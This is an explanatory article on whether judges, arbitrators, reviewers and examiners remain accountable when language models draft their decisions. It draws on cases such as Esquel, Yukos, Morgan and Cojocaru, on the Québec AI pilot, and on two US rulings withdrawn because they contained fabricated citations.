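# Accountability when professional decisions may be ghostwritten by language models

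## What is a ghostwritten decision, and why does it matter who wrote the reasons?

A ghostwritten decision is one whose stated reasons come largely from someone or something other than the person who signs it. Judges, arbitrators, peer reviewers and examiners must make decisions and usually explain them in writing. The people affected have generally assumed that the explanation is the signer's own, or that the signer at least supervised whoever helped with it. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write such an explanation in seconds, and often nothing in the text shows that a model wrote it.

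In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, convicted a man of robbery. The defence had asked him to throw out two pieces of evidence: footage from neighbours' security cameras, and an expert's comparison of that footage with the accused and his car. Part IV of the judgment rejects both requests, on the grounds that the defence had not shown how the lack of formal records for the footage harmed it, and that expert reports are commonly dated later than the day set for starting the work. Suppose the judge worked through the two objections and wrote that passage himself, or suppose he asked a model to deal with them, pasted in its answer and signed. The text of the judgment and the prison term of two and a half years would be the same in both cases.

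In a trial judgment, the line just above Part IV read, in Spanish, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel took the line as objective evidence that the trial judge had used a generative AI assistant, and annulled the conviction. Judge Carina Estefanía, who wrote the leading opinion, remarked that the appeal judges would never have found out without the stray line. Five months later the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed their decision in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The two courts disagreed about whether the origin of the text could invalidate it.

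### The four offices

"Decision-maker" is a convenient word for anyone whose office it is to decide, but the four offices differ in how exposed their reasons are.

| Office | What the holder decides | Who can challenge it | Who sees the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Who wins a lawsuit; whether an accused person is guilty, and the sentence | The losing side, by appeal to a higher court | The parties and, as a rule, the public |
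| Arbitrator | A dispute that the parties have agreed to settle outside the courts | Either party, by asking a court to set the award aside, usually on narrow grounds | The parties, and often nobody else |
| Peer reviewer | Whether a paper or grant proposal is good enough; strictly a recommendation, which an editor, conference chair or funder may reject | The authors, by rebuttal or complaint to the editor | The editor and the authors; sometimes all readers |
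| Examiner | The mark for a script, or whether a thesis passes | The candidate, through the institution's appeal procedure, which often excludes disputes about academic judgement | The candidate, who may get only a mark |

The losing side's lawyers are paid to check every reference in a published judgment. An arbitral award has at least one reader with a similar motive, and in April 2026 that was enough for the Superior Court of Québec to set one aside, after finding that the arbitrator had relied on non-existent references central to his reasoning (BLG, *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026), a law firm's account of the case). Authors can object to a peer review, but they commonly don't know who wrote it and so cannot question the reviewer directly. An examination mark given without explanation leaves almost nothing to check.

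### Degrees of use

Knowing that a decision-maker "used AI" tells you very little. eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge’s Guide* (2026) describes a handbook with 19 uses for judges alone, from converting handwriting to drafting routine orders. Most uses in any of the four offices fall somewhere on this scale, on which the model does more of the work at each step:

1. Correcting language. The decision-maker writes the text, and the model fixes the grammar, rephrases or translates. Sir Colin Birss, Chancellor of the High Court in London, described a close relative of this in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026): the judge finishes the judgment in the normal way, and a model then suggests how to anonymise it.
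2. Summarising the file. The model condenses what the parties, authors or candidates submitted. Judge Christopher McNall did this in a British tax case, First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber)'s *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). He treated the summaries as a first draft and checked them for accuracy.
3. Research. The model looks for law, literature or facts, either inside a document that the decision-maker supplies or in whatever it absorbed during training. In one American appeal, which a footnote in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) records, the majority and the dissent traded rival ChatGPT queries about whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge.
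4. Drafting reasons for an outcome already chosen. The decision-maker settles who wins, and the model writes up why.
5. Proposing the outcome. The model reads the case and recommends or announces a result. For *Judge AI* (2026), researchers had a model "decide" cases that human judges had already decided in an experiment. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges did, much as a group of students had. The researchers did not conclude that models should replace judges; they thought the answer might depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judging is.

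Any text of a decision or its reasons that a model writes is an AI draft, even if a person edits it afterwards. A decision becomes ghostwritten around the fourth step, though the boundary is not sharp. A summary can largely determine the decision if it leaves out the argument that should have won.

In the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (August 2026), Québec's four levels of court distinguish two kinds of selection in summarising. Descriptive selection means restating what someone said or wrote, and in what order, in a way the judge can check against the source. A model may help with this under strict conditions. Normative selection means picking out what is relevant, decisive or credible, which the courts reserve for the judge. They also advise against using a model to draft any of the analysis or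 to steer the outcome.

They also advise against giving a model a draft judgment, even for polishing. This looks stricter than the English practice that Birss described, but much of the difference comes from confidentiality concerns. English judges have a private version of Microsoft's Copilot on their own platform, as McNall explained in his decision, but no Québec court yet has an authorised, secure tool.

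### How a model writes, and why it can invent sources

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a request, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. It doesn't look anything up unless the developer has connected it to a search engine or a database. Legal citations have a rigid form (two names, a year, a volume, a page), so a model can produce a convincing one whether or not the case exists. A fabricated citation is a reference to, or quotation from, a source that does not exist or does not say what the writer claims.

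Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model whose probabilities match real frequencies must, at the prediction stage, make up arbitrary facts at a certain rate. Arbitrary facts are those that a model cannot work out from the rest of its training text, and the ones at risk are those that tend to appear there only once. Their analysis gives no statistical reason for errors about things that appear more than once, among which they include references to books and articles. On this account, an invented citation to a well-known case is a defect that developers could remove.

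Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination persists because developers grade models much as schools grade pupils. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and zero from admitting ignorance. Training against such tests therefore rewards guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has a better than 50% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues propose a change of this kind to the scoring of the tests that developers already compete on.

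A fabricated citation is good evidence that the signer did not check the source. It is weaker evidence of who or what wrote the passage, since people misquoted cases and misremembered titles long before language models existed.

### What reasons are for

The common law historically did not require courts to give reasons for their decisions. As late as 1976, Bora Laskin, then Chief Justice of Canada, wrote that there was no legal requirement to do so. In *R. v. R.E.M.* (2008), one of his successors, Beverley McLachlin, described how far the law had moved, and the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that a trial judge must give reasons where an accused person's innocence is at stake.

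One purpose of reasons is to show the losing party that someone heard the case. 33 Bedford Row's *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision* reproduces a passage in which English judges stress that the losing party above all should be in no doubt why it lost. McLachlin quoted the English judge Lord Denning, who wrote in 1955 that by giving reasons a judge "gives proof that he has heard and considered the evidence".

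Reasons also let others find mistakes. Lawyers use them to decide whether to appeal, and a higher court can correct only the errors it can see. On 22 October 2026, a US appeals court vacated an injunction and moved the case to another judge because the trial judge's orders had cited fabricated parties, fabricated quotations and a case that did not exist (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). Without written orders, those errors could not have been found. Reasons also guide later work. Later courts follow the reasoning of earlier ones, authors use reviews to revise their papers, and students learn from examiners' comments.

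Finally, writing reasons disciplines the writer. An American judge observed in 1942, in a line McLachlin repeats, that a strong impression of the facts often "gives way when it comes to expressing that impression on paper". The Australian judge Michael Kirby likewise thought that having to give reasons could make officials more careful and rational (Supreme Court of Victoria, 2017).

Ghostwriting damages some of these purposes more than others. A later court can apply a clearly stated rule whoever drafted it, and an appeal court can look up a citation in an AI draft as easily as in any other. Denning's proof is more vulnerable, because a fluent account of the evidence proves that the judge considered it only if the judge had some part in producing the account. The discipline of writing reasons may be lost altogether, because a judge who never tries to write down an impression never discovers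 that it can't be put into words.

One serious reply is that juries give no reasons, yet people accept their verdicts. NJCA's *Judicial Decisions* (2011), a handbook from Australia's national judicial college, attributes that acceptance to the integrity of the trial, the judge's accurate instructions on the law and the collective wisdom of a representative group. So reasons are not the only possible source of legitimacy. But a judge sitting alone or a peer reviewer cannot draw legitimacy from a group.

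The other reply comes from *R. v. R.E.M.* itself. McLachlin held that reasons must show why the judge decided as he or she did, but need not show how the judge got there, in what she called a "watch me think" fashion. If reasons only have to justify a decision, and not record the thinking behind it, it may seem not to matter who drafts them. This is a good argument about what an appeal court should demand of a text, but a weaker defence of ghostwriting, because it assumes that the judge did reach the decision. A model asked to justify a result supplies reasons why somebody might reach it, and these need not be the reasons that persuaded the person who signs. Kirby (2007) made the point about appellate judges, writing that reasons have to "reflect the conscientious opinion of the particular judge". He also noted that some tribunals keep standard paragraphs setting out the basic law, which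 seems harmless where the law is settled.

### Writing, deciding and answering

Who wrote the text, who made the decision and who answers for it are questions that can have different answers, as they already did for judges with law clerks and arbitrators with tribunal secretaries. In the British tax case, a model wrote first-draft summaries, but McNall did the weighing himself and put his name to all of it: "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material."

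The Esquel appeal judges thought the trial judge had probably delegated his decision, because a model had apparently written the ruling on the two key pieces of evidence and nobody knew what he had asked it. That would breach the duty to decide in person, which bars someone appointed to decide from handing the decision to another. Chubut's highest court rejected the inference. It held that using a tool does not in itself prove that the tool replaced the judge's deliberation, and that annulment requires a substantial violation of constitutional guarantees or concrete harm to a party. It also held that, because deliberation is secret, the appeal judges should have accepted that the reasons belonged to the judge who signed them. This rule is workable for appeals, but it comes close to settling who decided by presumption, and it is hard to see what evidence short of an admission could rebut that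 presumption.

Nearly everyone agrees that the person who signs a decision must answer for it. The Québec courts state that no error can be blamed on the tool. Birss, in Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, called the idea of a judge blaming AI for a non-existent case "obviously ridiculous". But answerability also requires being able to explain and defend the decision when questioned, and signing it doesn't give that ability to someone who has never worked through the reasons.

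Who wrote a decision is a question of fact, but a leftover line like the one in Esquel will seldom settle it. People who suspect an AI draft may therefore turn to a detector, software that estimates from a text alone whether a language model wrote it. A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as AI-written. The base rate is the share of all tested texts that are AI-written.

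The share of a detector's accusations that are false depends on its error rates and on how common AI-written decisions are. If models wrote 20 of 1,000 decisions, a base rate of 2%, a detector that catches 90% of AI-written texts and has a 1% false positive rate would flag 18 of those 20 and about 10 of the 980 that people wrote. More than a third of the accusations would be false. If models wrote 200 of the 1,000, the same detector would correctly flag 180 decisions and wrongly flag 8.

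## How did the law treat ghostwriters before language models?

Judges signed opinions drafted by others long before language models existed. In the United States, law clerks, most of them recent graduates who work for one judge for a year or two, commonly write the first draft of an opinion. The judge edits it, heavily or hardly at all, and issues it without mentioning the clerk. Many arbitrators have a tribunal secretary, who organises the file and may also draft. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Problem of Padawan*, a post on an arbitration blog, secretaries often help to write awards that run to hundreds of pages. Recent court decisions tolerate even a complete first draft by a secretary, as long as the arbitrators make the decision themselves.

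Clerks' drafting rarely leads to litigation, because the parties have no easy way to find out what the clerk did. The law on ghostwritten decisions therefore comes mostly from cases where the drafter was a lawyer for the winning side, a civil servant or a tribunal secretary.

### Judges who adopt a party's draft

An American judge who tries a case without a jury must set out findings of fact, and busy judges have often asked the winning side's lawyers to write them. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). Phyllis Anderson sued Bessemer City, North Carolina, for refusing to hire her because she was a woman. After the trial, the judge announced in a short memorandum that she had won. He then asked her lawyers for detailed findings, let the city object to their draft, and issued findings that drew heavily on it. A federal appeals court disapproved of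 this method, examined the findings closely and reversed the judgment.

The Supreme Court restored the judge's decision. The justices criticised judges who copy findings word for word, since lawyers who know they have won are tempted to exaggerate. But they held that even copied findings are the court's own, and that an appeal court may reject them only if they are clearly erroneous, the same test that applies to findings a judge writes alone. It helped that the judge had decided the case before asking for the draft, and that the other side had seen the draft.

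Canada's Supreme Court faced a more extreme example in *Cojocaru* (2013), a claim over brain damage that a child suffered at birth. The trial judge found for the family in a judgment of 368 paragraphs, but only 47 were mainly in his own words, by the count in Ontario Insurance Law (2013). He had copied most of the rest from the plaintiffs' written submissions without saying so. Two of the three appeal judges ordered a new trial, as York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) recounts. They thought copying on this scale was enough to displace the presumption of judicial integrity and impartiality, under which courts assume that judges do what their oath requires.

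The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It treated the complaint as one about fair process, so the defendants had to show that the process had failed. Copying alone does not show this, even without attribution, though the court discouraged copying extensively or without naming the source. A court may set the judgment aside only if the circumstances would persuade a reasonable observer that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently. There were signs that this judge had done so, since he had rejected some of the plaintiffs' submissions, as the University of Hong Kong notes in its summary, and had discussed some issues in his own words.

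Despite the presumption, the result could still be corrected on appeal in the ordinary way. After holding that the judgment was validly the judge's own, the Supreme Court examined the merits and, as Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013) reports, upheld liability against only one of the defendants. An appeal court could find the errors without deciding how hard the judge had thought. But the copying itself came to light only because the plaintiffs' submissions were on file and could be compared with the judgment, whereas an AI draft has no such original in the court record.

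### The one who decides must hear

The best-known American statement of the duty to decide in person is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). In June 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum rates for the agencies that sold animals at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies sued, alleging that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff. The trial court struck out those allegations, and the Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. The statute required a full hearing, and "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary did not have to attend the hearing, and his staff could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but he had to consider it himself.

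The Secretary then testified that he had dipped into the record, which held some 10,000 pages of testimony, "to get its drift", and had taken the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument home to read. Officials of the Bureau of Animal Industry, which had argued the government's side, had written 180 findings, and he had signed them with a few changes to the rates. He described the order as "my own independent reactions" to those findings.

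When the case returned in 1938, the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the Secretary had understood the evidence well enough, but struck down the order because the agencies had not seen the proposed findings until the order arrived and so could not answer them. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes compared the Secretary with a judge who lets the plaintiff's lawyer write the findings, discusses them with that lawyer in private and adopts them before the other side has seen them. He wrote that no court would hesitate to set such a decision aside. The judge in Anderson's case avoided this error by showing the city the draft.

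The Secretary issued a new order in 1939, and the agencies' lawyers questioned him in court about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order and said the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that such questioning of a judge would destroy judicial responsibility, and that officials who decide cases deserve the same respect. American courts have since allowed such questioning after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, but the challenger must first find evidence of it without questioning the official.

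The *Morgan* litigation established that a decision-maker must personally consider the case, but also that the losing side may not ask whether he or she did. There is a good reason for the second rule, since without it every disappointed litigant would want to cross-examine the judge. The two rules also worked tolerably together in 1938, because the department's own papers and officials showed who had written the findings. When authorship is hidden and the papers don't reveal it, the second rule protects a decision-maker who quietly breaks the first. The ruling of Chubut's highest court in the Esquel case, which rested partly on the secrecy of deliberation, has much the same effect.

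### The assistant in the Yukos arbitration

The largest dispute over a ghostwriter concerned awards of just over $50 billion. Three companies that had held most of the shares in Yukos, a Russian oil company, claimed that Russia had destroyed it through tax demands and a forced sale to seize its assets. They relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in the energy sector. A tribunal in The Hague, Yves Fortier, Charles Poncet and Stephen Schwebel, ruled for them in July 2014.

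In November that year Russia asked the Dutch courts to annul the awards, mainly on the ground that it had never validly agreed to arbitrate. It also argued that the arbitrators had handed part of their job to Martin Valasek, the tribunal's assistant. As Živković describes the claim in *The Challenge of the Yukos Award*, Fortier had told the parties in 2005 that Valasek would give administrative help and act as a contact. Valasek billed 3,006 hours, 2,625 of them in the phase that covered the merits hearing and the drafting of the awards. The arbitrators averaged 1,661 hours each in that phase, according to Puertas and Álvarez in *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal’s Secretaries*. Russia said administrative work could hardly explain the difference, because two staff members of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case, had already spent more than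 5,200 hours on it. When Russia asked what Valasek had been doing, the tribunal declined to give details, citing the confidentiality of its deliberations. Russia took this as a sign that he had joined in them.

Russia then turned to stylometry, which attributes texts to authors by measurable habits of style. It hired two linguists, Carole Chaski and Walter Daelemans, to compare the awards with earlier writings by Valasek and by each arbitrator. Both reported being more than 95% certain of their conclusions. Chaski attributed to Valasek at least 60–70% of the three most important chapters, which covered preliminary objections, liability and the amount of damages. Daelemans attributed at least 41% of those chapters to him. Both minimums could be correct, but the gap between them suggests that the measurement was rougher than "95%" implies.

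No court decided whether the linguists were right. The District Court of The Hague annulled the awards in April 2016 because it found no valid agreement to arbitrate. It saw no need to rule on the assistant, as Aceris Law's *The Role of the Arbitral Tribunal Assistant in the Yukos Awards* (2016) notes. The Hague Court of Appeal, which reinstated the awards in February 2020, did have to address the assistant's role.

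The appeal judges assumed, for the sake of argument, that Valasek had drafted large parts of the three chapters, but held that this did not matter. They reasoned that a linguist can say who probably wrote a text, but not whether the writer acted on his own authority or followed instructions from people who took responsibility for the result. They also rejected Russia's distinction between memoranda, which an assistant could perhaps write, and the decisive parts of an award, which he could not. What mattered was whether the arbitrators checked the text, and Russia had not argued that they accepted Valasek's drafts indiscriminately. The tribunal should have told the parties more about his role, but the omission was not serious enough to justify annulment.

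The court's refusal to hear Valasek as a witness is hard to defend. Russia had offered to call him, and the court refused because it was already assuming he had written the drafts. But Russia wanted to ask him about his contribution to the decision-making as well as his hours. The court then rejected the complaint because Russia had not shown that he took part in the decision-making.

When the issue reached the Dutch Supreme Court, Advocate General Vlas (2021), whose role was to give the judges an independent opinion before they ruled, defended the outcome. He thought the appeal judges had been entitled to read the offer of evidence narrowly. He accepted that proving improper delegation is "never easy", but considered the burden fair because the accusation is so serious and courts should be slow to interfere with awards. Russia objected that the duty to decide in person would mean little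 if arbitrators could delegate the writing of a whole award and prove their own involvement merely by signing it. Vlas agreed that a signature does not prove that the arbitrators did their job, but said the challenger still had to prove that they had not.

In November 2021 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021), the highest court to consider arbitration's most closely watched ghostwriting dispute, rejected the complaint about the assistant. It gave no reasons, which Dutch law allows when a complaint raises no question of general legal importance. In the same judgment, it sent the case back on a separate allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that allegation in 2024, and the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal on 17 October 2025. The shareholders are still trying to collect, and the High Court of England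 and Wales' *Hulley Enterprises Ltd v. The Russian Federation* (2026) deals with their attempt to enforce the awards in London.

### Secretaries in England and Italy

The High Court of England and Wales reached a similar conclusion in *P v Q* (2017). The case began with a slip similar to the stray line in Esquel. The chairman of a tribunal meant to email his secretary to ask for a reaction to a letter from one of the parties, but he sent the email to that party's lawyers. The party tried to have the two other arbitrators removed, alleging that they had let the chairman and secretary do their work on three procedural decisions. Gowling WLG's *Application to remove arbitrators dismissed* records that the secretary had spent far more time on the case than either of those two arbitrators.

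Mr Justice Popplewell refused to remove them. He held that an arbitrator may not use a secretary in a way that impairs the arbitrator's "non-delegable and personal decision-making function", but that asking for the secretary's views does not prove this has happened. He compared the secretary to a judge's law clerk, whose opinion a judge can hear and still decide independently. He thought an experienced former judge like the chairman was especially able to do this. But he said the best practice is not to ask a secretary for views on the substance of the dispute.

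The party had also asked to see the arbitrators' communications with the secretary. Bird & Bird's *English court rules on the role of tribunal secretaries* quotes the answer that a court would order such disclosure only "in the very rarest of cases, if ever". Wolters Kluwer's *Where Angels Fear to Tread* concludes that improper delegation is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to prove. The same problem arose in *Morgan*, but over testimony rather than documents.

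A challenge can succeed when the arbitrators' own admissions provide the proof. In *Sacheri v. Robotto* (1989), an Italian case that Živković describes, the arbitrators had no legal training and hired a lawyer to write their award. They openly admitted that they could decide only technical questions about construction. Italy's Supreme Court held that they had delegated the decision, because they could neither have conceived the lawyer's text nor critically examined it. Together with the Yukos ruling, this makes the decision-maker's ability to check the draft more important than who wrote it.

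### Is a model like a clerk?

A language model differs from a judge's clerk in several ways, although lawyers who see nothing new in AI drafts usually compare the two. A judge picks a clerk after reading the candidate's work and usually after an interview, and learns over months where the clerk is careless. Few judges know a model that way, and its supplier may change it without telling them. A clerk also owes duties, which a model cannot, although its supplier can. International Bar Association guidelines, which Živković cites, hold tribunal secretaries and assistants to the same independence and impartiality as the arbitrators, including the duty to disclose conflicts of interest. Confidentiality is the easiest difference to fix. A public chatbot may pass a draft judgment to a company outside the court, but a private system like the one English judges have need not.

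Supervision is less clear-cut. Puertas and Álvarez conclude from the Yukos ruling that arbitrators should guide the assistant beforehand and scrutinise the draft afterwards. A judge can do both with a model, and a careful judge may well supervise a model more closely than a careless judge supervises a clerk. But a model drafts in seconds, which removes the days of conversation in which a judge and clerk might have discovered that they disagreed.

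A judge can also question a clerk, who can admit to not having read an exhibit or to never having found the argument on damages convincing. A model asked why it wrote a passage will generate a plausible explanation, which may have little to do with how the passage came about. Being able to question the writer mostly helps the judge, since courts seldom let the losing side question a clerk or secretary, as Russia discovered. But a clerk or secretary might still talk one day about how a decision was written.

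Human ghostwriters leave traces, too. Russia noticed Valasek because he had billed for his hours, and its linguists could test the suspicion because he had published under his own name. A model doesn't bill the parties for its hours, and it can imitate many styles, including the judge's.

A judge's responsibility for a judgment never depended on the clerk's ability or impartiality. The drafters in *Anderson* and *Cojocaru* were worse than unaccountable, because they were paid to make one side win, yet the courts still treated the judgments as the judges' own. If a judge may adopt text written by the winning side's lawyer, it is difficult to see why a model's text should be off limits in principle.

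This argument seems right about who takes the blame, and using a model gives a decision-maker no new excuse. It is weaker at showing that the decision-maker actually decided. Courts in the older cases could presume that partly because the facts made it likely. The judge in *Anderson* had announced the result before the lawyers began to write, and the Yukos arbitrators had each billed well over a thousand hours. A judge who gets both the result and the reasons from a model in an afternoon may sign a judgment that looks just as good, and the same presumption would protect it.

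## What has happened when judges used language models to draft?

Nobody has counted the judgments that language models drafted. The evidence consists of a survey of American federal judges, a Québec court's evaluation of its own pilot project, and a few rulings that became public controversies because someone noticed a mistake.

### How many judges use AI

In December 2025 a team at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges about AI, and 112 replied. According to Northwestern's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, more than 60% of the respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

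The list included chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as well as the AI features of legal databases, and judges were more likely to use the specialist legal products. They most often used the tools for legal research (30%) and document review (15.5%). A judge who once tried an AI search counts towards the 60% as much as one who has a model draft every order, so that figure is weak evidence about ghostwriting.

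Daniel Linna, who led the study with V.S. Subrahmanian, thinks a random sample provides a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges. The judges the team asked were a random sample, but fewer than a quarter of them answered. If none of the others has ever used AI at work, the real share in the sample is about one in seven, and if all of them have, it is about nine in ten. Neither extreme is plausible, but it is hard to know whether the replies overstate or understate use. Judges who are enthusiastic about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it, but those who use it privately had a reason to keep quiet that December, because two colleagues had recently had to explain to a Senate committee how AI errors got into their rulings.

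The judges also reported on their clerks and other staff, and 39.8% said that people in their chambers used AI for legal research. About a fifth formally ban AI in chambers, 17.6% discourage it, a third permit or encourage it, and nearly a quarter have no official policy. But judges can report only the use they know about. One of the two judges who had to explain themselves to the Senate already had a ban when an intern used ChatGPT.

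### The Québec pilot

The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) evaluates a 98-day AI pilot in the province's main trial court. The court set up the pilot partly because several of its judges were already using ChatGPT and similar products on their own. Of 13 participants surveyed at the start, nine had used AI regularly or occasionally, and one never had.

Forty-two judges volunteered. The organisers grouped them by area of law, region and comfort with technology, then randomly drew 22 judges, about 11% of the court, from across the groups. Each judge got access to nine "agents", chatbots restricted to one job each. One improved writing, one translated, one corrected the format of citations and one gave technical support. The other five looked up passages in four statutes and an internal manual on family law. The organisers instructed the agents to refuse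 requests to draft a judgment, help decide a case or summarise a long document, though they acknowledged that a determined user could get around these instructions. They also told the judges not to enter confidential information, because they could not guarantee that all processing would happen in Canada.

The trial borrowed its design from medical research, where participants sometimes start a treatment at different times so that researchers can compare each person before and after. One group of judges had the agents throughout, one lost them before the end and one got them late. The organisers also planned a control group with no access, but dropped it because weekly meetings and individual support for participants left them no capacity to run it.

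The judges opened 893 sessions, more than half of them with the writing assistant. Nineteen judges completed the final survey, and 17 of them had used the agents to revise or rephrase text. Twelve had used them for "writing support", which could mean anything from choosing a better verb to drafting a whole paragraph. Sixteen said the agents made some tasks more efficient, and the same number said the agents were useful without undermining their judgment. But nine thought the answers needed significant checking, and four said the agents had sometimes sent them in a wrong direction.

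The three groups differed sharply in how they rated the experience:

| Share of judges who... | Access throughout (7 judges) | Access withdrawn early (6 judges) | Late start (6 judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| called the experience positive or very positive | 100% | 17% | 83% |
| said the agents contributed something concrete to their practice | 100% | 17% | 67% |
| thought the agents compatible with the judicial function | 100% | 50% | 100% |

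The court concluded that uninterrupted access to the agents matters more than when access begins. With six judges in a group, one judge's answer changes a percentage by 17 points, although differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Only two of the six judges who lost the agents noticed a gap in their work afterwards, so resentment at losing something useful may not explain the results.

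The pilot's main weakness is that it measured judges' opinions of the tools rather than any effect on their judgments. Nobody compared the speed, accuracy or appeal record of judgments written with and without them. The Superior Court of Québec found it reassuring that no respondent reported AI influencing a decision, but a judge might not notice such an influence. It also called hallucinations marginal, with fewer than ten documented cases, but that total can include only the errors that somebody caught. One of them, an invented first name for a journal author, turned up in a test of just ten questions. Some of the court's conclusions are also more positive than its data support. It reported that use of every agent grew, although its own figures show use of the criminal law agent falling by 15% and of the bankruptcy agent by 45%.

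Before the launch, the supplier updated the agents' underlying model to the next version of GPT-4. The agents' behaviour changed so much that the court had to retest all nine, which delayed the start by several weeks. A judge working alone with a commercial chatbot would probably not have run those tests.

The court recommended offering the agents to all volunteer judges and loosening the limits on the writing tools. Four months later, Québec's courts issued more cautious joint guidelines, which advise against using a model even to polish a draft.

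The press had meanwhile reported concerns that an earlier Superior Court judgment might have involved AI and might contain hallucinations. Nobody has established that a model was involved. The court declined to comment because the case was before the Québec Court of Appeal, but it did say that the judge gave the ruling before the pilot began.

### Two rulings withdrawn on one day

On 23 July 2025, two American federal judges in unrelated cases withdrew rulings that contained invented material, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. Both judges later confirmed that someone in their chambers had used AI.

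The first ruling came from Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey. Investors in CorMedix, a company developing a treatment for catheter infections, had accused its directors and officers of misleading them. On 30 June Neals refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, sent him a letter listing errors in the opinion. Neals had attributed quotations to earlier decisions that did not contain them, and had said courts refused to dismiss cases that they had in fact dismissed. He had also attributed two statements to the defendants that, according to Lichtman, the investors had never alleged they made. One, quoted in Grassley (2025), was that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing".

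Lichtman's letter did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. The errors were reason enough to withdraw the opinion, whatever their cause. The next day Neals announced that he had entered the opinion "in error" and had it removed from the public record. On 19 August he issued a new opinion, which again refused to dismiss the case. Outsiders cannot tell whether the errors had never affected the result or whether Neals had settled on the result and needed only to fix the reasons.

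In the second ruling, on 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges, which a group of teachers, students, parents and organisations had challenged. His order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association. It attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory". It also relied on sworn statements from four people who appear nowhere in the court file, and claimed without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

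The state's lawyers reported the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, stamped 20 July by the court although he had signed and dated it 22 July. The state then asked him to put the original back on the record and explain what had happened. It expected an appeal, according to News From The States, and wanted the appeal judges to have the complete history.

On 1 August Wingate refused to explain further. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he relied on his power to correct clerical mistakes and noted that neither side had asked him to lift the order. News From The States pointed out that the corrected version still cited a 1974 appeal ruling, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, and Mississippi Today questioned whether that case existed.

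### What the judges said had happened

Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent both judges a list of questions on 6 October 2025, when neither had given the parties a full explanation. He contrasted Wingate's silence with the treatment of a lawyer in another of Wingate's cases, whom a magistrate judge had ordered to explain under oath how a brief came to cite non-existent authorities. Grassley (2025) asked Wingate how those citations differed from the mistakes in his own order that he had called clerical.

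Neals (2025) replied on 20 October that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone, breaking both the judge's rules and the law school's. He said someone had then published an early draft before the usual checks. Neals had banned generative AI only verbally, and had since put the ban in writing. Legal research could explain the invented quotations from court decisions, but it does not obviously explain the two invented statements attributed to the defendants. Grassley had asked for the cause of each error, but Neals did not address them individually.

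Grassley had also complained that the new opinion never mentioned the withdrawn one. Neals corrected him, since a footnote in the new opinion acknowledges that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". But the footnote does not mention that the draft contained invented quotations or that ChatGPT was involved.

Wingate (2025) wrote a day later that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the case file. He too blamed an early draft that had not gone through review. He explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm facts rather than errors in the core legal reasoning. That distinction is hard to accept for the claim about cancelled programmes, because a judge has to consider what harm a law would do before blocking it in this way.

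The unreviewed draft also does not explain why *Cousins* was still in Wingate's corrected order, which he issued after the state had given him good reason to check the rest of the original. His letter does not mention the case.

The two letters also share several sentences almost word for word. Both judges describe their chambers' standard practice in the same terms and call the published text "a draft that should have never been docketed". Judges in New Jersey and Mississippi are unlikely to have chosen the same wording independently, so one probably borrowed from the other or both worked from a common text. People often write official letters that way, and it doesn't make either account untrue, but readers can't tell who wrote these explanations for ghostwritten rulings.

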